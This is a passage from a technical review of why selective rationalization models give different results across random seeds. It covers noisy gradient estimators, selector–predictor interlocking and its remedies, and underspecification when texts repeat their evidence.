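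$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature pushes $S$ towards 0 or 1. In the straight-through version, the predictor receives a hard mask that keeps the word if $S$ is above 0.5, but the gradient calculation treats the mask as if it were $S$. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) states the cost: the backward pass differentiates a computation that the forward pass didn't perform, so the gradient is generally biased, or wrong on average.

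The one-word example shows the size of the trade. Let the loss be $1 - z$, which also gives it a value for a partly kept word. Working out the averages gives:

| Estimator | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with 10 added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | −0.25 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 5 | −0.048 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | −0.167 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
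| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | −0.248 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

At a high temperature, the gradient estimate has almost no noise but is only a fifth of the true gradient. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 brings the mean of the estimate close to the true gradient, but the noise is then more than twice the signal.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove all the bias. If the loss were $1 - z^3$ instead, it would still be 0 for a kept word and 1 for a dropped one, so the true gradient would still be −0.25. But the straight-through estimate at low temperature would average about −0.37, because it uses the slope of the loss at the hard mask. That slope is −3 for a kept word and 0 for a dropped one, averaging −1.5, whereas going from dropped to kept changes the loss by only −1. Wu notes that straight-through gradients work well in practice despite the bias, and that researchers are still trying to explain why.

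The usual compromise is to start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1. This adds a starting temperature, a final temperature and a cooling rate to the settings to choose. Rationale researchers adopted the method early, partly for stability. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) used it in a model like Lei and colleagues' to encourage "fast and stable convergence".

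### The HardKumaraswamy gate

Bastings and colleagues obtained a usable slope differently. For each word, their selector outputs two numbers that set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The program draws a value, stretches the range slightly past both ends (to between −0.1 and 1.1, for instance), and clips anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is the word's gate. With that example range and both shape numbers at 0.5, the gate is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. In the rest, it is a fraction, and the predictor receives a scaled-down version of the word's vector.

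The draw is a smooth function of the two shape numbers and a uniform random number, except at the clipping points, so ordinary backpropagation can compute gradients through it. The expected number of selected words also has an exact formula, which removes the noise from the length penalty when the draws are independent. Bastings and colleagues describe their gradient estimator as unbiased, which is true for an objective that allows words to be partly selected. It is biased only relative to the original objective, in which each word is either selected or not.

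The gate improved average results. On the palate ratings of the beer data, 89.8% of the words it selected were in the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for a reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model trained with REINFORCE. Bastings and colleagues don't report how much these figures varied across seeds.

With the gate, Guerreiro and Martins still had to tune the automatic adjustment of the penalty weight carefully for each dataset. They couldn't use early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving, because it often favoured models that had selected almost all the text. Even so, they found the gate much easier to tune than REINFORCE, and suggest this is because its gradients vary less and it controls the length of the selected text directly. Length control didn't help on its own, though. When Bastings and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the model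 with all-or-nothing draws, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

### SPECTRA removes the sampling

Guerreiro and Martins designed SPECTRA to need no random masks at all. Its selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and a layer then finds the mask that solves

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \Big[ \sum_i s_i z_i + r \sum_i z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i z_i^2 \Big]$$

with every $z_i$ between 0 and 1 and their sum no larger than a budget. The bonus $r$ rewards keeping neighbouring words together. Strictly, the pair products are relaxed to fractions too. The squared term is what makes training possible. Without it, the best mask would stay the same under small changes in the scores and then jump, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. With it, the mask moves smoothly. For a single word with no neighbours and enough budget, the solution is simply the score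 clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

The gradients are exact, but as with the HardKumaraswamy gate, they are for an objective that allows words to be partly selected. In the single-word case, a word whose score is well below zero also gets no gradient of its own, because a small change in the score leaves its selection value at 0. Removing the sampling therefore doesn't guarantee that dropped words can be selected again.

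Guerreiro and Martins compared SPECTRA with six alternatives that used the same kind of recurrent network, with five seeds each. The table gives the lowest and highest scores. The first three models had to select one unbroken span of fixed length at test time. Sparsemax and fusedmax are attention layers that can give words a weight of exactly zero, and fusedmax also favours equal weights for neighbouring words.

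| Selector | Random masks in training | Hotels: label F1 | Hotels: rationale F1 | Beer: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | yes | 0.34–0.72 | 0.12–0.15 | 0.18–0.42 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | yes | 0.34–0.69 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.37–0.42 |
| Gumbel-softmax | yes | 0.65–0.84 | 0.29–0.48 | 0.41–0.42 |
| HardKumaraswamy | yes | 0.88–0.92 | 0.37–0.57 | 0.00–0.90 |
| Sparsemax | no | 0.87–0.92 | 0.07–0.31 | 0.41–0.55 |
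| Fusedmax | no | 0.77–0.90 | 0.09–0.31 | 0.29–0.53 |
| SPECTRA | no | 0.90–0.92 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.56–0.68 |

The label scores on the hotel reviews fit the noise explanation well. REINFORCE has by far the widest range and SPECTRA the narrowest. SPECTRA was also steady on the other classification datasets, where its label F1 varied by at most 0.02.

SPECTRA seems fairly insensitive to its budget above a minimum. On SST, label F1 was 0.58 with a budget of 2% and 0.73 with 5%, then stayed at about 0.80 from 10% to 20%. On the hotel reviews, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.91 over the whole range. These figures come from one seed. Guerreiro and Martins also chose a temperature and the neighbour bonus by hand from short lists, and they don't report how much those choices matter. The extra computation is modest on short texts but not on long ones such as the IMDB film reviews, where an epoch took 600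 seconds, compared with 120 for REINFORCE.

### What remains without sampling

The rationale scores fit the noise explanation less well. Neither sparsemax nor fusedmax uses random masks, yet sparsemax's rationale F1 on the hotel reviews ranged from 0.07 to 0.31, and fusedmax kept 3% of the beer reviews in one run and 98% in another. Initial weights, data order and dropout must have been enough to produce those differences.

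REINFORCE looks steadier than either of the other two on the hotel rationales only because all its runs were poor. Annotators marked about 10% of the text, so picking 15% of the words at random would give a rationale F1 of about 0.12.

Neither sparsemax nor SPECTRA samples, yet SPECTRA's rationale scores on the hotel reviews had a quarter of the spread of sparsemax's. Something other than the absence of sampling must have steadied them, and the obvious candidate is SPECTRA's budget on rationale length. Sparsemax has no control over length and kept between 2% and 4% of the hotel text depending on the run, which by itself changes the highest F1 it could reach. Some of SPECTRA's advantage over REINFORCE may therefore come from the budget too, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of not sampling.

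Adding a baseline is a cleaner test because it reduces the noise without changing the rest of the model. Over five datasets and two ways of selecting words, the baseline narrowed the range of prediction scores in four of ten comparisons and widened it in five, sometimes only by a rounding difference. The range of rationale F1 narrowed in all four comparisons, most clearly on the beer reviews. Guerreiro and Martins used a moving average of past losses as the baseline, which removes the constant part of the noise but not the fluctuation from other words. A failure to help would therefore be only weak evidence against the noise explanation, while the narrower F1 ranges are some evidence for it.

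Sampling doesn't always make results vary widely across seeds, either. Guerreiro and Martins also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, where the selector chose which words in the two sentences to match. Results for a version with Gumbel noise varied by only 0.01 over three seeds, the same as for the versions without noise. That selector had to match every word to another, so it couldn't collapse to an empty selection.

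These results suggest that noise explains the failures of REINFORCE well, but not all the differences between runs. Without sampling, a selector and its predictor can still settle on a poor choice, and the next explanation builds on this.

### Newer estimators

Researchers have continued to look for gradients with less noise and bias. Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, give the predictor a hard selection of exactly $k$ items, but compute the gradient from the exact probability that each item is among the $k$. They report lower bias and variance than earlier estimators, and better results at selecting words as explanations. *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) tests another estimator on the beer reviews, selecting 5, 10 or 15 words. It reports a spread over ten models, but each model had its own split of the held-out reviews,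 so the spread mixes differences in training with differences in the test data.

*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) shows that a gradient estimator with low noise can still fail if it is too biased. The paper studies ReinMax, a less biased refinement of the straight-through estimator, in networks that compress data into discrete codes. ReinMax's gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for straight-through. Replacing one random quantity in ReinMax with its most likely value lowered this to 2.9, but added so much bias that the estimator didn't work in practice. The paper's two new estimators reduce the noise while adding less bias, and they trained better models than ReinMax did. Neither was tested on rationale models.

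Dai and Goebel's results are the most informative recent ones on rationale models themselves, because they used the same estimator and cooling schedule throughout. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy over ten seeds. The selector keeps about 15% of an image's 196 patches and about 10% of a film review's 256 tokens.

| Data | Networks | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
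| IMDB film reviews | BERT Mini | 0.863 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 10 classes | ViT Base | 0.964 | 0.009 |
| CIFAR-10 images, 10 classes | ViT Tiny | 0.797 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 20 broad classes | ViT Base | 0.830 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 images, 20 broad classes | ViT Tiny | 0.645 | 0.005 |

The spread on the film reviews is barely larger than the 0.003 of an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. The smallest image network had a spread of 0.054 on one dataset and 0.005 on the other, although the images had the same number of patches and the selector kept the same share. The choice of estimator alone can't explain a tenfold difference. But the amount of noise also depends on the predictor's slopes, and Dai and Goebel didn't measure the noise. The spread they report for the film reviews may also be slightly too low, because while tuning the length penalty they averaged only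 seven to nine of the ten runs at some of the lowest weights, without giving a reason.

They also trained small models to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger, already trained rationale model, while still learning from sampled masks. The spread of the smallest image network on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.054 to 0.003. Evidently, training can be very steady even with sampling when the selector has a clear target for each word. But every small model imitated the same teacher, which would make the runs similar anyway.

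Dai and Goebel had small models imitate a model of the same size to test whether the steadier signal or the teacher's knowledge mattered more. Mean accuracy rose from 0.797 to 0.82, compared with 0.936 for the stronger teacher. They conclude that more stable optimisation helps, but that learning from good rationales helps much more. Because the comparison uses average accuracy, it provides little evidence about the spread between seeds.

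None of these experiments is a direct test, which would change only the number of masks drawn per text (for example 1, 10 and 100) and measure how much the selected words vary across seeds. If noise were the main cause, that variation should shrink as the number of masks grows.

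## The case that selector and predictor reinforce each other's early mistakes

Even with exact gradients, a run could end with the selector choosing uninformative words, because what each network learns depends on the other. If the selector starts with uninformative words, the predictor adapts to them and stays bad at predicting from any others. Switching to more informative words then raises the loss, so training keeps the uninformative ones. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. It would make results depend on the seed, because the seed determines both networks' initial weights.

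Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, describe a beer review in which the reviewer disliked the smell and wrote "stale cereal grains dominate". Lei and colleagues' model correctly predicted a negative rating, but its entire rationale was a hyphen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selector may have kept hyphens in negative reviews by chance early in training. The predictor would then have learned to treat a hyphen as a sign of a negative rating, which would have reinforced the selector's choice. They didn't trace the training of this run, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

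### Two sentences and four losses

Yu and colleagues explain the trap with a text of two sentences, one of which is more informative about the label. The selector picks one sentence, and the predictor fits one or the other. Each combination has an illustrative loss:

| | Predictor fits the better sentence | Predictor fits the worse sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the better sentence | 1 | 10 |
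| Selector picks the worse sentence | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the selector picks the worse sentence and the predictor fits it, giving a loss of 2. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both change together.

Now let the selector pick the better sentence with probability $\pi$. The expected loss is $20 - 19\pi$ if the predictor fits the better sentence and $2 + 8\pi$ if it fits the worse one. A predictor that always adapts fully gets the smaller of the two:

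$$L^*(\pi) = \min(20 - 19\pi,\; 2 + 8\pi)$$

The loss is 2 when the selector always picks the worse sentence and 1 when it always picks the better one. In between, it rises to a peak of 7.33 at $\pi = 2/3$, where the two lines cross. Because gradient descent reduces the loss from its starting point, a run ends on the better sentence only if it starts above $\pi = 2/3$. A run that starts below that value ends on the worse sentence, even if it initially picks each sentence with equal probability ($\pi = 0.5$).

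A real predictor adapts gradually, so the outcome depends on how fast it learns relative to the selector. Let $q$ be the degree to which the predictor fits the better sentence, from 0 to 1, with the losses mixing in proportion, and start both $\pi$ and $q$ at 0.5. Picking the better sentence then gives an average loss of 5.5, compared with 11 for the worse one, so $\pi$ rises. But fitting the better sentence gives an average loss of 10.5, compared with 6 for the worse one, so $q$ falls. With small gradient steps on both quantities, the run ends on the better sentence if the predictor's learning rate is less than about 1.5 times the selector's, and on the worse one if it is higher.

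### The concavity theorem

Yu and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the peak in the middle. The selection policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible selection in each text, and $\theta$ denotes the predictor's weights. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss $L(\pi, \theta)$ is an average of losses weighted by these probabilities, so it is linear in $\pi$. The loss after the predictor has adapted is $L^*(\pi) = \min_\theta L(\pi, \theta)$. Because $L^*$ is a minimum of linear functions, it is concave, meaning that it never dips below the straight line between any two of its points.

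The proof takes one line. Mix two policies in proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the best predictor for the mixture. Then

$$L^*(\beta\pi_1 + (1-\beta)\pi_2) = \beta L(\pi_1, \theta^*) + (1-\beta) L(\pi_2, \theta^*) \ge \beta L^*(\pi_1) + (1-\beta) L^*(\pi_2)$$

The equality holds because the loss is linear in the policy. The inequality holds because $\theta^*$, a single predictor used for both policies, can't achieve a lower loss on either policy than that policy's own best predictor.

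A concave loss can have many local minima at the corners, where the selector always makes the same choice for a given text. But the theorem applies to probabilities over whole selections, and Lei and colleagues' simplest selector instead sets a probability for each word. The loss is then concave in each word's probability separately, but not necessarily in all of them together. The theorem also doesn't cover the selector's weights, which are what training adjusts.

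### When the barrier disappears

A straight line is also concave, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a barrier. Suppose the same predictor has a loss of 1 on the better sentence and 2 on the worse one. The expected loss is then $\pi + 2(1-\pi) = 2 - \pi$, which falls linearly as $\pi$ rises. Gradient descent therefore leads to the better sentence from any starting $\pi$ above zero.

Such a predictor is plausible, because a network that can learn to predict from sentences about a beer's colour can usually also learn to predict from sentences about its smell. The trap must then come from which sentences the predictor has been trained on. If the selector picks the better sentence in one draw out of a hundred, the predictor rarely trains on it and predicts poorly from it for a long time. The selector's gradient is also tiny at such probabilities, as in the one-word REINFORCE example. If the selector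 never picks the sentence, the predictor never learns to use it.

This reinforcement depends on the predictor being untrained on the words the selector leaves out, so timing matters more than the shape of the loss. Narrowing the selection slowly, or also training the predictor on other words, should prevent it.

One kind of barrier remains even with a more capable predictor. Suppose one selector keeps the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, and another does the reverse. With a matching predictor, each has a loss of zero. But in an even mixture of the two, the position of the kept word doesn't indicate the class. If the words themselves don't either, the loss for two balanced classes is 0.69, the same as guessing. The straight line in the two-sentence example requires the chance of picking each sentence to be the same for every text, so the selector's choice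 can't reveal the class.

Interlocking can occur without random masks. Yu and colleagues argue that it can also happen with sparsemax attention, because the predictor never sees the words with zero weight and doesn't learn to use them. That would help explain why Guerreiro and Martins' sparsemax runs differed so much on the hotel reviews.

### How narrow the predictor becomes in practice

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, looked for this narrowness in ordinary runs. They split the loss for a rationale $Z$ and label $Y$ into two parts:

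$$\text{cross-entropy} = H(Y|Z) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y|Z)\,\|\,P(\hat{Y}|Z)\big)$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the rationale, no matter which predictor reads it. The second is the error added by this particular predictor, whose output is $\hat{Y}$. The selector receives only the sum as feedback. In the two-sentence example, if no predictor can do better than 1 on the better sentence, then 9 of the 10 comes from this predictor's poor fit.

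On the ratings for look, after about 100 epochs, a single training step changed only about 4% of the selection, or roughly two tokens in a text of 256. From then on, agreement with the annotators and accuracy on the validation reviews stopped rising, while accuracy on the training reviews kept rising. This growing gap in accuracy suggests that the predictor was memorising details of a nearly fixed selection. The small changes in selection alone prove little, since a selector that had found the right words would also stop changing.

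Liu and colleagues also gave the trained predictor human-marked rationales from hotel reviews. It sometimes classified these less accurately than the words its own selector had kept. They conclude that the predictor doesn't fit the better rationales, which is what we would expect from interlocking. This assumes that the human-marked words are the most informative ones. If the selector had signalled the label through its choice of words, the predictor would also do worse on human-marked words, even if they weren't a better option that training had missed.

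An obvious remedy is to train the predictor first on all kinds of input, but this failed when Liu and colleagues tried it with random selections. They trained a predictor for 300 epochs on randomly chosen words, froze it, and then trained a selector for another 300. The model didn't work at all. For the look ratings, annotators marked only about 18% of the text on average, so most of what the predictor read was irrelevant. Random masks are therefore a poor way to train a predictor that handles every possible selection, even though such a predictor is easy to assume in theory. Carton and colleagues had more success training on full texts, which always contain the evidence.

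### A2R, a partner that reads the whole text

Yu and colleagues' own remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor during training. The selector gives each sentence a weight, and the weights sum to one. The added predictor takes the whole text as input, with each sentence scaled by its weight. The ordinary predictor receives only the sentences with the largest weights.

The selector minimises the added predictor's loss plus $\lambda$ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictors' outputs, which measures how far they disagree. The ordinary predictor minimises its own loss plus the same divergence term, and sends no gradient back to the selector. Only the selector and the ordinary predictor remain after training, so words outside the rationale still can't affect the prediction. During training, the added predictor receives even sentences with small weights,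 so it can learn to use them before the selector has settled.

Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the loss with soft weights is convex and so has no bad local minima. Roughly, the loss must curve upwards strongly enough as the weights change, and a predictor fitted to one set of weights must not do much worse on another. They admit that some of these assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice, and add a special case in which the predictor is very powerful and no two word vectors point in the same direction.

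That special case shows a drawback of soft weights. The predictor can identify every word whose weight isn't zero, so the loss is the same for all weightings that leave no word out. This flat loss contains no traps, but it also doesn't guide the selector toward the right sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that soft attention can reach its lowest loss while giving the worse sentence more weight. They use the disagreement term to correct this.

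In their tests, A2R worked reasonably well for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 2. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 over ten epochs made results slightly worse in almost every setting, although it had seemed promising because it would let the soft branch find a good region first.

### Forcing a bad start

Yu and colleagues tested their account by inducing the trap. In Beer-Skewed, they trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 epochs, then began joint training. The first sentence is usually about the beer's look, and it contains the marked evidence for smell in only 0.5% of the test reviews and for palate in 0.2%.

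Each training review in Beer-Biased begins with an added comma or full stop. The mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time, so it was a less accurate clue to the label than the right sentences were. The table compares A2R with Lei and colleagues' model, usually called RNP. "First" is the share of test reviews in which the model selected the first sentence.

| Setting | Rating | RNP: rationale F1 | RNP: first | A2R: rationale F1 | A2R: first |
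|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, 10 epochs | Smell | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Skewed, 15 epochs | Smell | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| Skewed, 20 epochs | Smell | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Skewed, 10 epochs | Palate | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Skewed, 15 epochs | Palate | 1.3 | 83.1% | 27.7 | 58.0% |
| Skewed, 20 epochs | Palate | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |
| Biased, 70% | Smell | 63.4 | 12.6% | 69.0 | 12.2% |
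| Biased, 75% | Smell | 52.3 | 25.3% | 60.5 | 20.9% |
| Biased, 80% | Smell | 3.4 | 99.9% | 53.2 | 29.8% |
| Biased, 70% | Palate | 47.3 | 24.3% | 50.1 | 18.8% |
| Biased, 75% | Palate | 0.6 | 100.0% | 47.9 | 22.0% |
| Biased, 80% | Palate | 0.6 | 100.0% | 43.5 | 29.6% |

The longer the bad start lasted, the more often both models stayed on the first sentence, which shows that a bad predictor at the start can ruin the final rationale. Yu and colleagues don't report the spread of these scores, but the seed is unlikely to explain the same trend on both ratings.

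RNP's accuracy in the skewed palate runs was only 75.6 to 77.3%. According to the counts Liu and colleagues give in *FR*, about 77% of the validation reviews for palate are positive. If Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on those reviews, as the matching totals suggest, these runs did no better than a model that always answers "positive", and comparing their accuracy with the share of positive reviews would have revealed the failure.

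The three biased runs that collapsed onto the first sentence are weaker evidence for interlocking than the skewed runs. Their accuracies were 80.0 to 83.3%, close to the roughly 84% that RNP reached for both ratings on the unmodified data. The punctuation was nearly as useful as the right sentence, so reinforcement only had to outweigh the small gain in accuracy from switching.

#### The soft version failed too

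One result doesn't fit the concavity explanation. After 20 epochs of bad training on palate, A2R failed as badly as RNP. Yu and colleagues then set $\lambda = 0$, so that the selector learned only from soft attention. In theory, this should remove interlocking, but the model still failed. Its rationale F1 was 2.2%, and it chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time.

One suggested explanation is that the predictor's gradients had saturated. The gradient of the cross-entropy at the output is the gap between the predicted probability and the true label, so a predictor that gives the right label a probability of 0.99 has a gap of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for an undecided one. After 20 epochs on the same first sentences, the predictor may have memorised so many training labels that almost no error was left to correct.

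That is a reasonable guess, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure the gradients. If it is right, saturation probably also contributed to RNP's failure in the same setting, and the experiment can't show how much of that failure was due to a concave loss. The result fits better with the broader idea that a predictor trained too much on the wrong words stops giving the selector useful feedback.

#### Without sabotage

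On the unmodified beer reviews, A2R's rationale F1 was 70.0 ± 0.4 for smell and 58.0 ± 0.5 for palate, compared with 65.9 and 51.0 for RNP. For look, the two scored about the same, at 72.9 ± 0.8 and 72.8. If interlocking depends on how training starts, RNP's scores should vary much more from run to run than A2R's, but the table gives standard deviations only for A2R, so readers can't check this.

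Yu and colleagues offer some evidence of interlocking from training. When learning to predict smell or palate, RNP selected sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs. But the share apparently fell after that, so the selector was at least partly able to abandon its early choice.

### Other ways to break the loop

Later remedies act on different parts of the loop. Most of the original tests report only averages or single scores, but Ruggeri and Signorelli later ran three of these methods with five seeds.

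| Method | What it changes | Spread over seeds reported |
|---|---|---|
| A2R | The selector learns through a predictor that reads the whole text | Yes, but not for the models it beats |
| FR | Selector and predictor share an encoder | Not in the original tests; later by Ruggeri and Signorelli |
| Unequal learning rates | The predictor learns more slowly than the selector | Not in the FR tests of this idea |
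| MGR | Several selectors train one predictor | By Ruggeri and Signorelli |
| G-RAT | A module that reads the full text guides both parts | Not in the original tests; later by Ruggeri and Signorelli |
| VER | Training randomly swaps some of the selected words | Yes, for the models it beats too |

#### A slower predictor or a shared encoder

*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2023) proposed separate learning rates for the two networks. Liu and colleagues had already tried this for *FR* in 2022, training RNP on the smell ratings with different pairs of rates. Rationale F1 was usually better when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, and best when its rate was about a fifth of the selector's. This is consistent with the two-sentence example, where a fast predictor learns to rely on the worse sentence before the selector stops choosing it. Each pair of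 rates has only one score and no measure of spread, so the exact ratio may not mean much.

Yu and colleagues may instead have favored the predictor. Their default learning rate was 0.001, but they used 0.0001 for updates with the policy gradient, the REINFORCE-style estimate of the selector's gradient. If the predictor in their RNP runs learned at the default rate, its rate was ten times the selector's, which may have made interlocking look more common than it needs to be.

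Finding a good ratio between the two networks' learning rates requires a search. FR avoids this by giving the selector and predictor the same encoder (the layers that turn words into vectors) but separate output layers. The shared layers then learn at one speed. They also process the full text during selection, so Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor can no longer specialise in whatever the selector happens to keep.

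They prove that FR's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made up entirely of uninformative words, which would stop it from learning the hyphen trick. But the proof assumes that the model has already reached the optimum, so it can't show that a run with a bad start will reach it. They also acknowledge that the proof covers only idealised models.

On the unmodified beer reviews, FR's rationale F1 for smell was 73.4, compared with 58.1 for RNP. After the 20-epoch bad start on palate, FR still scored 52.9, compared with 0.6 for both RNP and A2R. The difference is large, but the comparison is not well controlled. Liu and colleagues took the RNP and A2R scores from Yu and colleagues, whose models select whole sentences, whereas FR selects words and learns with Gumbel-softmax.

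Partial sharing gives a better-matched comparison. With three-layer encoders on the hotel cleanliness ratings, rationale F1 was 9.4 with no shared layers, 7.6 with only the first shared, 21.8 with the first two and 38.3 with all three. Accuracy was 96 or 97% in all four cases. RNP scored 31.6 on the same ratings with a one-layer encoder. Since these are single scores, a bad seed could account for part of the drop from 31.6 to 9.4.

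#### Several selectors

*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to training the predictor early on with pieces of text picked by a single selector that hasn't learned its task. MGR trains several selectors with one predictor, so the predictor sees a wider range of words. If each of three selectors independently had an even chance of starting on the worse sentence, all three would do so only one time in eight.

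This should make results steadier, but in Ruggeri and Signorelli's tests MGR's rationale F1 had the widest spread of the five models on both datasets. Training the predictor on more varied input evidently isn't enough by itself. The selectors may drift towards the same words once the predictor relies more on some of them, although those tests didn't measure this.

#### Guidance from the full text

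In *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, Hu and Yu (2024) add a guidance module that classifies the full text using noisy attention weights. Their method, G-RAT, pulls the selector towards the words with high weights and the predictor's output towards the module's output. Training starts by mainly guiding the selector and gradually shifts to guiding the predictor. The rationale model can't influence the module, so its early mistakes don't spread to it. In this respect, G-RAT resembles distillation, where a model learns from a teacher.

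Removing either kind of guidance lowered rationale F1 on the unmodified smell ratings, from 76.6 with both to 65.3 without the guidance for the selector and 69.2 without the guidance for the predictor.

Hu and Yu also tested the sabotage that Ruggeri and Signorelli later used, in which keeping or dropping the first token reveals the label. They stopped the sabotage when this choice matched the label 55 to 80% of the time. The table shows rationale F1 after joint training.

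| Match with label | Smell: RNP | Smell: FR | Smell: G-RAT | Palate: RNP | Palate: FR | Palate: G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 61.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| 60% | 62.3 | 71.1 | 74.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| 65% | 45.9 | 42.8 | 73.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.6 |
| 70% | 43.1 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

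G-RAT tolerates much worse starts than the other models, but it can still fail. Hu and Yu gave its guidance module the same sabotaged encoder to keep the comparison fair, so the module had to recover before it could help.

Several scores fall from respectable to near zero in a single step, such as G-RAT's on palate, which drops from 50.4 to 1.1. A barrier between good and bad outcomes would produce sudden drops like these. Accuracy was at least 79% in 33 of the 36 runs, and the worst G-RAT run on palate was 86.9% accurate, so accuracy again did not reveal most of the failures.

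FR does far worse here than in its original test. In 2022, Liu and colleagues trained the selector until its first-token choice matched the label 76% of the time, and FR still reached an F1 of 51.0 on palate. Hu and Yu kept the length and continuity penalties on during the sabotage, which they consider closer to how real training could fail. How well a remedy seems to work evidently depends heavily on how the experimenter creates the bad start.

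#### Swapping some of the words

The 2025 remedy follows from the failed attempt to train a predictor on random words. Liu and colleagues reason that a selector usually finds fairly good words, so the best selection should differ from its choice by only a few words. Their method, VER, trains the predictor on similar selections. It drops each selected word with probability 0.3 and replaces each dropped word with a randomly chosen unselected one. If the selector keeps 20 words, the predictor receives about 14 of them plus 6 others.

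VER's tests are the most useful here for judging seed sensitivity because Liu and colleagues ran both RNP and VER with the same five seeds. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of rationale F1.

| Ratings | RNP | VER |
|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 72.0 ± 1.5 |
| Beer: smell | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 70.0 ± 3.1 |
| Beer: palate | 51.2 ± 4.0 | 59.9 ± 4.7 |
| Hotels: location | 52.6 ± 1.9 | 56.1 ± 0.4 |
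| Hotels: service | 46.8 ± 1.4 | 48.0 ± 0.6 |
| Hotels: cleanliness | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 38.3 ± 0.7 |

VER had a higher average than RNP on all six sets of ratings and a smaller spread on five. The largest change was on smell, where one trapped run out of five could produce RNP's standard deviation of 10.4. Four runs at about 70 and one at about 46 would give roughly the reported mean and spread. In that case, VER's gain would come almost entirely from avoiding the bad run. But the table doesn't include individual scores, so this is only one possible pattern.

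On the other ratings, RNP's spread was between 0.8 and 4.0 points. RNP therefore doesn't seem to regularly fall into a much worse solution, although all five runs could have been stuck in similarly poor solutions. Interlocking may happen only occasionally under ordinary seeds, at least with these settings.

VER doesn't make every model steady, either. On the look ratings, its rationale F1 was 47.2 ± 7.9 with BERT as the encoder, while the spread was only 1.5 with small recurrent networks. The BERT runs also used a shorter target length, about 10% of the text instead of 15%, so the wider spread may come from either change.

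## The case that the training objective leaves the choice of words open

Noisy gradients and interlocking both explain seed sensitivity as a failure of training. A third explanation is that runs would differ even if training went perfectly, because the objective has no single best solution. The objective depends on the selected words only through the prediction loss and the two penalties. If many selectors reach the same lowest total, the seed determines which of them a run ends on, a problem called underspecification. Drawing more masks or slowing down the predictor wouldn't fix this, since each run would only reach its own solution more reliably.

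A run trapped by interlocking should have a higher training loss than a run that escaped it. Under underspecification, by contrast, two runs can have the same loss and accuracy but select different words.

### Texts that repeat their evidence

*Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) includes a film review that calls the script "utterly absurd" and the plot "unbelievable and contrived", and says the writing "lacks any consistency or intelligence". Any one of these phrases is enough to show that the review is negative. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown note that film reviews often repeat the same relevant information many times.

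Suppose a review contains $k$ phrases that are each sufficient, and the length limit leaves room for one. If two runs each pick a phrase at random, the probability that they pick the same one is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

On reviews with three sufficient phrases, the runs agree one time in three, even though their loss is identical. If 40% of the reviews have one sufficient phrase, 30% have two and 30% have three, the expected agreement is 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65.

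That figure is an average over many pairs of runs, and a single pair can be far from it. Each run trains one selector for all texts, so its choices tend to follow a pattern. If one selector favours complaints about the script and another favours complaints about the plot, they will disagree on every review that contains both, whereas two selectors that favour complaints about the script will agree on all of those reviews.

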